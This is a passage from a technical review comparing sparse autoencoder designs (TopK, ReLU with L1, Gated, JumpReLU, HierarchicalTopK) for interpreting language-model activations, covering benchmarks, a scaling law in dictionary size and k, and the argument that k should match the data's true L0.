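The refinement can't change the dictionary or which latents are active, so any harm an L1 penalty does to either remains. The best evidence of such harm comes from Gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. A Gated SAE uses one part of the encoder to select the active latents and another to estimate their values, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first part.

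In their Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether removing shrinkage would be enough for L1 autoencoders to match Gated SAEs. They took L1 autoencoders trained on a one-layer language model, froze the encoder and decoder directions, and learned a new scale and offset for each latent's value. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to Gated SAEs of the same width. They concluded that most of the Gated SAEs' advantage came from better encoder and decoder directions.

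Wright and Sharkey's repairs to Pythia-70m autoencoders brought similarly modest improvements in reconstruction. Rescaling the latents reduced the squared error by 6%, and rescaling them and retraining the decoder reduced it by 9%. The two repairs had a larger effect on the language model's text prediction, recovering 16% and 24% of the performance lost when reconstructions replace the original activations. Whenever they retrained any part of the encoder without the penalty, the code stopped being sparse, so their method could not correct a bad selection of latents.

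These experiments suggest that increasing the activations after training can't fully correct an autoencoder trained with a strong L1 penalty. They don't show how the penalty leads to worse directions.

### Reconstruction and downstream loss on GPT-2

For their main comparison, Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They compared TopK with ReLU plus an L1 penalty, Gated SAEs, and ProLU, a close relative of JumpReLU. They tuned the ReLU baseline a fair amount, trying four learning rates as well as the five penalty weights, and trained it for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. The baselines had about as few dead latents as the TopK autoencoders, or fewer, so dead latents don't explain the differences.

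With 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower squared error than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0, and about the same error as Gated. At an L0 of 128, the error fell faster for TopK than for ReLU as the dictionary grew. TopK's advantage over L1 is therefore larger in wide dictionaries, which researchers want for large language models.

A reconstruction can have a low squared error and still omit information the language model uses. To measure this, Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 8 with the reconstruction and recorded how much the model's prediction loss rose, a quantity called downstream loss. With 131,072 latents, TopK had the best trade-off between downstream loss and L0 of the methods compared, including Gated. At an L0 of 128, TopK autoencoders also had lower downstream loss than other autoencoders with the same squared error. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern on GPT-4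 but were less confident in those runs.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether single latents tracked properties that a good dictionary should contain, such as the sentiment or language of a text. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, they fitted a simple classifier to each latent's pre-activation and kept the best result. TopK generally scored better than ReLU, and both did much better than individual dimensions of the model's own activations. Gao and colleagues describe the measure as quite noisy, and it covers only properties chosen in advance.

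### Explaining latents with token patterns

A latent can seem easier to explain than it is, because an explanation can cover all its activations and still be too broad. For example, if a latent is active only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", the explanation "the word stop" has perfect recall but poor precision, since it also predicts many activations that never happen. Scoring precision with a large language model was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), whose explanations are short token patterns.

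N2G takes passages that activate the latent and finds, for each one, the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces the tokens in that ending with padding, one at a time. If the latent stays active, that position becomes a wildcard that any token can fill. Finally, N2G adds padding at the start to check whether the latent depends on the position in the text. It builds the explanation from up to 16 activating examples and measures recall on another 16.

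For autoencoders with the same number of latents and similar L0, TopK explanations had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU explanations. Their precision was slightly lower, at more than 0.9 times that of the ReLU explanations.

Gao and colleagues read this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. A ReLU latent can be weakly active on many tokens unrelated to its main pattern, and each of these activations lowers recall. TopK sets most of them to zero. This interpretation is plausible, but N2G can express only simple token patterns, so it provides little evidence about latents that respond to a topic or tone. It also weights all activations equally, so removing weak ones improves the score even if they would not have misled anyone.

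### Gated SAEs and a weak penalty

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, Gated SAEs matched TopK on reconstruction with 32,768 latents, even though they still use an L1 penalty. This is one of two results in the paper that count against a simple preference for TopK. An L1 penalty evidently does much less harm when it affects only which latents are active and not their values. In a separate paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that Gated SAEs often needed only half as many active latents as ordinary L1 autoencoders to preserve the language model's predictions equally well. They gave the L1 autoencoders dictionaries 50% larger to equalise training compute.

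Shi and colleagues warn that studies of Gated and TopK autoencoders differ in how they match widths, measure fidelity and treat dead latents. The fidelity measure can greatly affect how good an autoencoder looks. Work on Gated SAEs reports "loss recovered", a scale on which replacing the activations with zeros scores 0% and leaving the model intact scores 100%. Zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that even poor reconstructions score well. The largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2%, yet with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

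Gao and colleagues also tested applying TopK after training. They trained ReLU autoencoders with a weak L1 penalty, which left many latents active, and then kept only the largest activations at test time. This sometimes gave a better reconstruction than training with a stronger penalty to the same L0. Using a JumpReLU threshold at test time instead worked just as well. The earlier calculation shows how a weaker penalty can help. With λ = 0.1, the three values shrink to 0.95, 0.45 and 0.10, and keeping the largest two gives a squared error of 0.0275. That is close to TopK's 0.0225 and far below the 0.1025 for λ = 0.4.

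L1 therefore performs poorly at low L0 partly because the penalty alone is used to reach that L0. A ReLU baseline without this step looks worse than it needs to. The result does not show that a weak penalty is better than TopK, because the comparison was with stronger penalties.

Better reconstruction also did not make latents clearly easier for people to understand. In the Gated paper, raters scored 342 latents from Gated and L1 autoencoders on a scale from 0 to 2, mostly without knowing which design they were looking at. The Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, a difference that could be due to chance. L1 latents also recur more reliably when training is repeated from a different random start, an advantage that none of these measures captures.

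### The JumpReLU comparison

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with TopK and Gated SAEs in July 2024, a month after Gao and colleagues' paper. They used Gemma 2 9B, a much larger model than GPT-2 small, and trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on three kinds of activation at three layers. Each autoencoder saw 8 billion tokens. The TopK versions used the AuxK loss and a fast approximate search for the largest values, which gave results similar to an exact search.

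At a given L0, JumpReLU damaged the language model's predictions as little as TopK did, and often slightly less. It consistently did better than Gated. It also took less compute to train than TopK, because it handles each latent separately instead of ranking them. Both TopK and JumpReLU had more latents than Gated that were active on over 10% of tokens, which tend to be harder to interpret, but these never made up more than 0.06% of a dictionary, or about 80 latents.

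Five people rated latents from all three designs without knowing which was which, and found them similarly interpretable. The 135 ratings per design were probably too few to detect a difference of ten percentage points. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called JumpReLU a "mild improvement", which fits their data.

That mild improvement has had a large influence. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public release of more than 2,000 autoencoders, uses JumpReLU, citing its slightly better trade-off and the fact that the number of active features can vary between tokens. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopts JumpReLU for the Qwen3 models and cites *Gemma Scope* for the same advantage, so its choice adds little independent evidence about which design is better.

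### SAEBench and later benchmarks

Each of these papers ranked its own method at or near the top. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven designs under common conditions. The team trained over 200 autoencoders on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They scored each autoencoder on eight measures, one of which was loss recovered.

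For the widest dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, the ranking by loss recovered depended on L0. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK came first, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of the designs were close together, but ReLU was still last. TopK beat JumpReLU at low L0, whereas the JumpReLU paper ranked JumpReLU higher. The two comparisons used different models, widths and training code, and a small advantage for either design may disappear under such changes.

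ReLU with an L1 penalty also did worse than the other designs on four measures of how cleanly latents separate concepts. One measures absorption, which leaves unexplained gaps in when a latent activates. For example, a latent for "starts with S" might activate on most words that begin with S but not on a few that a more specific latent represents instead. Another tests whether zeroing a few latents can remove an unwanted association, such as gender, from a classifier meant to recognise professions.

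The L1 penalty matched or beat TopK on some tests. ReLU autoencoders with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 scored highest when a single latent had to identify a concept, and they did about as well as the rest at removing specific knowledge from the model. Gao and colleagues had found that TopK generally did better on a similar probing test. Karvonen and colleagues also found that probing does not distinguish well between designs, so neither probing result is a strong reason to choose one.

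*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) gives a more recent set of SAEBench measurements for ReLU and TopK. These are the results for the narrowest of three dictionary sizes:

| Autoencoder | L0 | Squared error | Rise in prediction loss | Latents that were ever active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 44 | 3.68 | 0.728 | 74.8% |
| TopK | 40 | 2.50 | 0.339 | 99.9% |
| ReLU | 79 | 3.04 | 0.526 | 75.9% |
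| TopK | 80 | 1.91 | 0.222 | 100.0% |
| ReLU | 224 | 1.98 | 0.259 | 76.3% |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 0.125 | 99.5% |

TopK with 80 active latents reconstructs slightly better than ReLU with 224. At equal L0, TopK raises prediction loss by less than half as much as ReLU. Some of this gap may come from inactive latents rather than shrinkage, because about a quarter of the ReLU latents were never active during the evaluation. But Gao and colleagues' ReLU baselines had few dead latents and still reconstructed worse than TopK, so inactive latents probably don't explain the whole gap.

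By 2025 researchers had largely moved on from plain TopK and plain L1. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art, and *SynthSAEBench* found the two about equal in reconstruction and the quality of their latents. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, had the best latents in *SynthSAEBench* and the best scores on five of the eight measures in SAEBench. Those in SAEBench selected their latents with BatchTopK. They reconstructed worse than TopK and BatchTopK, one sign that reconstruction curves can mislead about the features an autoencoder has found.

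## How k affects reconstruction and interpretability in GPT-2 and GPT-4

Researchers using TopK have to choose k themselves. They can't choose it by minimizing reconstruction error, because the error keeps falling as k grows. Gao and colleagues measured how fast it falls, then compared values of k on several measures of interpretability. These measures rank the values differently from one another and from reconstruction error.

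### A scaling law for dictionary size and k

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes on GPT-4 activations, with k between 32 and 512, until the error stopped improving. They found that the normalised error follows a formula in the number of latents n and the number of active latents k:

$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \, \ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k)$$

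The fitted coefficients are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The formula is easier to read with the first exponential written as a power of n:

$$L(n,k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The exponent on n depends on k through γ, so extra latents help more when more of them can be active at once. A larger k also reduces the error in any dictionary with more than about 490 latents, because γ then outweighs the positive β_k. Dictionaries used on language models are far larger than this. The second term does not contain n, so it sets a floor on the error that a larger dictionary cannot lower. This floor falls slowly as k rises.

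Take n = 131,072, whose natural logarithm is 11.78, and k = 32, whose logarithm is 3.47. The exponent in the first term is −0.500 + 0.901 − 0.200 − 1.715 = −1.514, and exp(−1.514) is 0.220. The floor is exp(−1.615), or 0.199. The total is about 0.42, so the autoencoder explains 58% of the variance. The same calculation for larger k gives:

| k | Power of 1/n | Shrinking term | Floor | Normalised error |
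|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 |
| 512 | 0.279 | 0.115 | 0.157 | 0.272 |

Doubling the number of latents lowers the part of the error that shrinks as the dictionary grows by 11% at k = 32 and by 14% at k = 128. If the scaling law holds that far, an autoencoder with k = 32 would need about 2.4 million latents to match the error of one with k = 128 and 131,072 latents. Larger dictionaries also need more training tokens to converge. On GPT-4, the number of tokens grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so doubling n takes about 1.6 times as many.

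The law holds only when k is small compared with the width of the activations, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that width. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, many trends in k bend well before that point, and at k = 512 the error depends much less on n.

Other work supports the form of the law more than its coefficients. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that, for autoencoders trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts, the error falls as a power of n at fixed k. The power ranges from 0.12 to 0.18 and rises with k, as the negative γ would predict. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the formula with terms for using only the first G latents of a dictionary and fits it to TopK autoencoders with about 16,000 to 65,000 latents. When G covers the whole dictionary,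 the fitted coefficients imply a power close to zero at k = 32 and about 0.12 at k = 128. Dictionary size again matters more at larger k, but the numbers are far from those for GPT-4, so anyone training autoencoders on a different model would have to fit the law again.

### The error that wider dictionaries leave behind

Gao and colleagues included a floor on the error in their fit because the fit was substantially worse without it. They had not expected to need one. Language models have a floor because text is partly unpredictable, but a large enough autoencoder can in principle copy any input exactly. The floor is therefore best read as a description of the autoencoder sizes they trained, not as a true limit.

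Their tentative explanation is that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the less structured ones are harder to reconstruct. At the extreme, some of the activation could be pure noise. They tested this case by training autoencoders with k = 32 on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions. The error fell as n to the power −0.04, where n is the dictionary size, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small activations. Doubling the dictionary therefore removes about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on real activations. Error from a noise component would shrink so slowly that it would look constant over any practical range of dictionary sizes.

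*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) proposes a second cause, curvature. A reconstruction with k active latents lies in a flat subspace of at most k dimensions. If the activations lie on a curved surface, a flat piece can touch it at one point but departs from it nearby, leaving an error that shrinks only slowly as latents are added.

To test this, they created 150 artificial surfaces, varying curvature and the number of dimensions independently, and trained TopK autoencoders on each with k = 32 and up to 4,096 latents. The autoencoders reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly. Among surfaces with seven or more dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the number of latents grew, while curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained more of the variation in the error that remained at 4,096 latents, at 51% compared with 23%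 for dimension.

Zaher and colleagues also fitted the law separately to all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 public JumpReLU autoencoders. The exponent of n varied widely between layers. It was low in the middle of the network and peaked about five-sixths of the way through, where it came within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 law's value at the same k. Gao and colleagues took their GPT-4 activations from that depth, so their law may describe one of the layers where a wide dictionary helps most. There is less evidence about floors in real models, because most layers had autoencoders of only two sizes, too few to estimate a floor. The six layers with more sizes support only a ranking, in which more curved layers had higher floors.

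### One active latent and an unlimited dictionary

Under the law, a larger n can at least partly offset a smaller k. At the limit, this trade-off produces a useless autoencoder. With k = 1 and unlimited latents, every possible input can have a latent pointing exactly at it. The error is zero and the code is as sparse as possible, but the one active latent only identifies the input. It doesn't break the input into parts, and it has nothing in common with the latent for a similar input. Gao and colleagues call such a solution "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

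Points on a circle illustrate how an autoencoder approaches the limit. At k = 2, four latents pointing left, right, up and down can reconstruct any point exactly, because the two active latents give the point's coordinates. At k = 1, the autoencoder has to use the latent with the nearest direction. Eight evenly spaced latents then leave an error of up to 15% of the squared length, and 100 latents leave at most 0.1%. The dictionary of 100 latents is almost as accurate as the dictionary of four and uses one latent per point instead of two, but its latents label 100 positions on the circle instead of representing the two coordinates.

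In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points on a circle and found that the autoencoders can slightly lower their loss by tiling the circle in this way. Complete tiling is infeasible in many dimensions, since covering every direction in 768 dimensions to within a 10% error would take more than 10³⁸⁰ latents. But a curved feature with only a few dimensions takes far fewer latents to tile, so an autoencoder could devote many of its latents to one such feature while its error and L0 both look good.

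Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, count the cost of identifying the active latents. If storing one activation takes B bits, a code with L0 active latents out of n needs at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 n)$$

bits per token. With B = 7, a public GPT-2 autoencoder that has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly takes 5,376. For the one-latent extreme, they imagine a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, which comes to about 2,006 bits by the formula. The paper gives 13,993, apparently from multiplying the two parts in the bracket instead of adding them, but both figures are higher than 1,405. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the extremes, because they are lossless and the public autoencoder explains only 93% of the variance.

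For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the same formula gives a description length of 768 bits per token at k = 32 and 3,072 at k = 128. The error is lower at k = 128, but the description is four times as long, so judging which autoencoder is better requires considering both error and description length.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders on MNIST, using settings that all gave the same error. Wide dictionaries with a low L0 learned latents resembling whole digits, and narrow ones with a high L0 learned small fragments. An intermediate setting gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes. Makhzani and Frey had seen a similar progression in their filters when they varied k, and their classifiers also did best at intermediate values.

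An ordinary dictionary can also achieve a lower L0 by adding unnecessary latents. Suppose that 20% of texts are in French, 20% are about law, and 10% are both. Two latents, one for each property, give an average L0 of 0.4. Adding a third latent for French legal texts, and turning the other two off when it is active, lowers the average to 0.3 without improving the reconstruction or adding a new concept. The third latent reduces description length only if the two properties occur together often enough.

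### Explanations, probes and effects on the output

Since reconstruction error and sparsity can both improve while the latents become less useful, Gao and colleagues evaluated the latents more directly, on GPT-2 small. The average latent was easiest to describe with N2G token patterns when the dictionary was large and k was small.

Precision and recall treat every activation as on or off, so Gao and colleagues added a test that accounts for activation values. They replaced each latent's activation with the value predicted by its N2G token pattern, decoded the result, and ran the rest of GPT-2 on it. The prediction loss was lowest for large dictionaries with a small k. In the best case, the model predicted text better than a bigram model, which looks only at the previous token. It still did much worse than with the autoencoder's real activations, so the patterns left most of what the latents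 contribute unexplained. Small k does well on this test partly because the test favors latents that N2G can express.

They also scored explanations written by a language model for 400 random latents from each autoencoder. The scores showed no clear trend with k, though they were somewhat sensitive to the dense solutions that appear at very large k.

Probe scores, which measure how well single latents track known properties such as sentiment, rose and then fell as k increased. The probes read pre-activations, so a latent can score well on inputs where it isn't selected, and k affects the score only by changing what the autoencoder learns in training. *Sparse but Wrong* later used probing on Gemma and Llama models to investigate whether there is a correct k.

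A third measure favours larger k. Gao and colleagues reasoned that if a language model's computation is sparse, a natural feature should affect only a few of its predictions. They set one active latent to zero at a time and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, at that position and later ones, over 16 positions in total. After subtracting the median change at each position, they computed

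$$\left(\frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert_1}{\lVert \Delta \rVert_2}\right)^2$$

where Δ lists all the changes. The result works as an effective count. If four scores change by the same amount and the rest not at all, it equals 4, and if one change dwarfs the others, it is close to 1. Dividing by the length of the list turns the count into a share.

Removing one of the autoencoders' latents affected between 10% and 14% of GPT-2's token predictions, compared with 60% for removing one dimension of GPT-2's own activations and about 64% for random changes. The share for latents fell as k increased, up to a point. One possible reason is that when few latents are active, each one has to represent more of the activation, so removing it disturbs more predictions. The effects are sparse only by comparison, because GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and 10% of that is still about 5,000 tokens at each position.

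No single k is best on all of these measures. A researcher who wants short descriptions of what activates each latent has reason to choose a small k, while one who wants to change the model's output by editing latents has some reason to choose a larger k.

### Dense latents near k = 512

At k = 512, probe scores and the sparsity of effects both got worse. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the fact that an autoencoder can learn the directions along which the activations vary most and use them on most tokens, instead of giving each feature its own rarely active latent. Principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing data, also uses the directions of greatest variation. A fixed set of 512 directions could cover two-thirds of the 768 dimensions, leaving out those that vary least, while a fixed set of 32 would miss too much.

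To detect such solutions, Gao and colleagues measured how often the 768 most frequently active latents were active, relative to k. These latents became dense in some autoencoders from about k = 256, and much denser at k = 512. The researchers also inspected the latents of the k = 512 autoencoders and found them noticeably harder to interpret.

An autoencoder with 2,048 latents and k = 512 scored misleadingly well on token-pattern explanations because its latents were active so often. The average latent was active on one token in four. When a latent is active on nearly every token, a pattern that predicts activity on nearly every token is easy to find and has high precision and recall. With 131,072 latents and k = 32, the average latent is active on one token in 4,096, so an explanation has to be specific to score well.

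Some latents are dense at any reasonable k. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the two most active latents were always the same pair. One was active on about 40% of tokens, increasingly so later in the text, and the other on about 35%, mostly earlier. Other dense latents responded to the first token or to repetition. Gao and colleagues suspect that TopK cuts off the lower values of the two position latents, which would otherwise be active even more often. A few dense latents are therefore not a sign that k is too large, though hundreds are.

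### Overfitting to the training k

A trained TopK autoencoder can run with a different number of active latents, k′, without retraining. Gao and colleagues tested this in a section of their 2024 preprint that the conference version omits. They hoped for a progressive code, in which adding latents in order of activation steadily improves the reconstruction.

TopK gave a progressive code only up to about the k used in training. Reconstruction error fell a little further for k′ slightly above k, then rose substantially as k′ grew. Makhzani and Frey had reported a similar small gain from extra latents on images, and Costa and colleagues found the same deterioration on activations from an image model. Gao and colleagues describe this deterioration as a kind of overfitting to k. The effect on the language model's prediction loss was milder.

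An extra latent can increase reconstruction error. Suppose the input equals one dictionary direction, and a second direction has a dot product of 0.6 with it. If the encoder and decoder use the same directions, the pre-activations are 1 and 0.6. At k′ = 1 the reconstruction is exact. At k′ = 2 the decoder adds 0.6 times the second direction, and the error rises from zero to 36% of the input's squared length. Training at k = 1 never penalises this error, because top-k always sets the second latent to zero on this input. If the input also contained a little of a third, perpendicular direction, adding that direction's latent would lower the error.

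Just above k, the gains from latents of the second kind apparently outweigh the harm from overlap, but further down the ranking they don't. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) ranked the active latents on each input by activation and compared the dictionary directions of neighbours in the ranking. In TopK autoencoders, neighbours became more similar further down the ranking, which fits this account.

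Replacing TopK with a fixed threshold after training makes the problem worse. If fewer than k latents pass the threshold on average, the error is the same as with TopK at that number of latents, but if more than k pass, the error is higher.

### Training on several values of k at once

The remedy that Gao and colleagues propose, Multi-TopK, adds a second reconstruction to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

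With k = 32, the autoencoder reconstructs each input once from 32 latents and once from 128, and the second error is weighted an eighth as much as the first. Latents ranked 33rd to 128th therefore also receive a gradient, so training penalizes any overlap they add. This was enough to give a progressive code at every k′ tested, and it nearly removed the difference between using TopK and a fixed threshold after training. However, the error at k itself was slightly higher.

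Balagansky and colleagues extend the idea to every number of active latents up to a maximum K. Their method, HierarchicalTopK, minimises the average

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert_2^2$$

where x̂_j is the reconstruction from the j largest activations. The largest activation contributes to all K reconstructions and the smallest to only one, so the loss puts most weight on getting the first few latents right.

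One such autoencoder, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B with 65,536 latents and K = 128, roughly matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders trained separately at k = 32, 64 and 128. This held at every number of active latents up to 128. With 64 active latents, for example, it explained 85.70% of the variance, compared with 85.77% for a TopK autoencoder trained at k = 64.

The advantage was largest with very few latents:

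| Active latents | TopK trained at k = 128 | HierarchicalTopK with K = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% of variance explained | 45.7% |
| 2 | 44.2% | 54.2% |

Balagansky and colleagues argue that this matters for interpretation because researchers usually examine the most active latent first. A better one-latent reconstruction doesn't guarantee a clearer latent, as the k = 1 limit shows, so they also scored how well automatically generated explanations predict when a latent is active. TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders trained at k = 128 tended to score lower than those trained at k = 32, in line with Gao and colleagues' token-pattern results. The HierarchicalTopK autoencoder scored almost the same at 128 active latents as at 32. All of these scores were automated, without human ratings of the latents.

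Lowering k after training also leaves some latents almost always inactive. Balagansky and colleagues counted the latents that were active on fewer than one token in 100,000. At k = 128, all the autoencoders had similar numbers of these latents, but at 64 and 32, TopK and BatchTopK had many more than HierarchicalTopK.

A running sum can produce all 128 reconstructions for an input, because each differs from the previous one by a single latent. At K = 128, a straightforward implementation took 43.9 milliseconds per training step and 19.8 GiB of memory. A specialised implementation took 10.6 milliseconds and 2.9 GiB, within the range of existing TopK implementations. Using only every eighth value of j in the loss gave the same quality as using them all. Using only every 64th value hurt reconstruction below 128 active latents but improved it above 128, so the choice of values affects how many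 active latents the autoencoder works well with.

The method did less well on a larger model, Qwen-2.5-7B, where it matched or beat the separately trained autoencoders up to 64 active latents but fell behind them at 128. A plausible reason is that the lowest-ranked latents have little influence on the loss. Balagansky and colleagues suggest changing which values of j the loss includes. Another way to make an autoencoder less sensitive to k is to add a sparsity penalty to TopK training, as in *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026).

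## Whether there is a correct k

In *Sparse but Wrong* (2026), David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso argue that k should match the data's true L0, the average number of features present in an input. On their account, an autoencoder trained at a different L0 learns directions that mix several features, and they think most autoencoders in use have an L0 that is too low. They disagree with the usual treatment of k as a trade-off between accurate reconstruction and easily described latents, in which any moderate value seems acceptable.

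### Two features and one active latent

The smallest example has two features, with perpendicular unit directions f₁ and f₂. Each input is f₁, f₂ or their sum. The autoencoder has two latents, no biases, the same directions for encoding and decoding, and k = 1. If latent 1 points along f₁ and latent 2 along f₂, the autoencoder exactly reconstructs inputs with one feature. On inputs with both, TopK drops one feature, which gives a squared error of 1.

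Now tilt latent 1 by an angle t towards f₂. When f₁ occurs alone, the reconstruction misses the part of f₁ perpendicular to the tilted direction, so the error rises from 0 to sin²t. When both features occur, latent 1 has a pre-activation of cos t + sin t. This is larger than latent 2's pre-activation of 1, so TopK selects latent 1, and the error is

$$2 - (\cos t + \sin t)^2 = 1 - \sin 2t$$

The tilt therefore raises the error by sin²t on the first kind of input and lowers it by sin 2t on the second. At 10 degrees, the increase is 0.03 and the decrease is 0.34. The table also gives the errors for k = 2.

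| Features in the input | k = 1, true directions | k = 1, latent 1 tilted by 10° | k = 2, true directions | k = 2, latent 1 tilted by 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ only | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| f₂ only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Both | 1 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.06 |

At k = 2 the tilt increases the error on every input, so training has no reason to leave the true directions. At k = 1 the outcome depends on how often the features occur together. If p₁ is the share of inputs with f₁ alone and p₁₂ the share with both, the average error changes by p₁ sin²t − p₁₂ sin 2t. The lowest value is at

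$$\tan 2t = \frac{2p_{12}}{p_1}$$

The best tilt is 32 degrees if the features occur together as often as f₁ occurs alone, and still about 6 degrees if they occur together only a tenth as often.

The formula closely matches the result of an earlier experiment by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*. They trained an autoencoder with a single latent on data where 20% of inputs contained f₁ alone, 5% contained both features, and f₂ never occurred alone. The formula predicts that the latent will contain 0.24 times as much of f₂ as of f₁, and they found about a quarter. They named the effect feature hedging. In that experiment the autoencoder had too few latents, whereas in *Sparse but Wrong* it has enough latents, but too few can be active at once.

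### Why correlation matters

The two-feature calculation leaves out the decoder bias, but the bias affects which features mix. In another run with a single latent, Chanin and colleagues made the two features independent. The latent then learned only f₁, although the two features still occurred together on some inputs. The bias learned f₂ at a strength of 0.2, the share of inputs that contained f₂.

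A bias adds the same amount of f₂ to every reconstruction, so it can make up for the average amount the latents miss. Tilting latent 1 towards f₂ then helps only if f₂ is more common than usual when f₁ is present, and tilting it away helps if f₂ is less common. With a bias, positively correlated features should therefore mix with a plus sign, negatively correlated ones with a minus sign, and independent ones hardly at all.

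Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that if some inputs contain more than k features, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the average error, because tilting some latent slightly lowers the error. The proof covers TopK autoencoders without biases and any number of perpendicular features, and it doesn't require the features to be correlated. But because all activations in the proof are positive, the tilt is always towards the missing feature. The proof therefore can't by itself explain the negative components in their experiments, which are probably due to the bias.

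### Artificial data with a known L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether training behaves this way on data generated from known features. Their smallest dataset has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature is positively correlated with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

The experiment used BatchTopK because it allows an average L0 that isn't a whole number. At an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five directions. At 1.8, it keeps 900 activations in a batch of 500 inputs, about 100 fewer than the total number of times features occur in the batch. This autoencoder started at the correct solution, but training moved it away, so a bad starting point can't explain the result. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature but no component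 of one another. When the correlations were negative, the same four latents gained a negative component of the first feature.

Negative correlations are common in text because most topics exclude most others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a small negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature. Such mixtures would also affect steering, in which a researcher increases a latent to change what the model writes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that steering often works poorly because mixed latents push the model towards combinations of features that never occurred in its training.

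The larger dataset has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 features per input. An autoencoder trained at an L0 of 11 learned all 50 directions. One trained at an L0 of 5 had no clean latents, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst. One trained at an L0 of 18 also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct. When L0 is too high, many dictionaries can reconstruct the data well, and training finds one of them. When L0 is too low, the mixed dictionary achieves a lower loss than the true one.

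At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder with the true directions. The higher error is about what one would expect, since the true dictionary has to leave out six features of size close to 1 on an average input. The trained dictionary recovers part of them because each of its latents combines features that are likely to occur together.

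This is a problem for the usual way of comparing designs, which is to plot error against L0 and choose the design with the lowest curve. On this data, the true dictionary reconstructs worse than the trained ones at every L0 below 11. *The Sparsity vs Reconstruction Tradeoff Illusion*, a post about the same experiment, reports that at an L0 of 1 the trained latents have almost no relation to the true features but reconstruct far better than the true dictionary. Better reconstruction at low L0, including TopK's lead over ReLU on GPT-2, is therefore weak evidence that a design finds better features. Chanin and colleagues found hedging in autoencoders with an L1 penalty too, so this doesn't show that ReLU is better.

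Correcting L0 late in training doesn't always fix the features learned at the wrong L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to the correct 11 over the first 25,000 steps, trained for another 5,000, and obtained the correct features. When they raised it from 2 to 11 on the same schedule, many latents stayed wrong. Makhzani and Frey lowered k during training to keep latents from dying, and this result gives a second reason to start with a high k.

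JumpReLU autoencoders were less sensitive to the sparsity setting. A wide range of penalty weights led to an L0 close to the correct value of 11, so training partly corrected for the choice of weight.

### A score that needs no known features

For a language model nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions become more alike. The latest version of the paper measures this with the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of dictionary directions v_i, for a dictionary of n latents:

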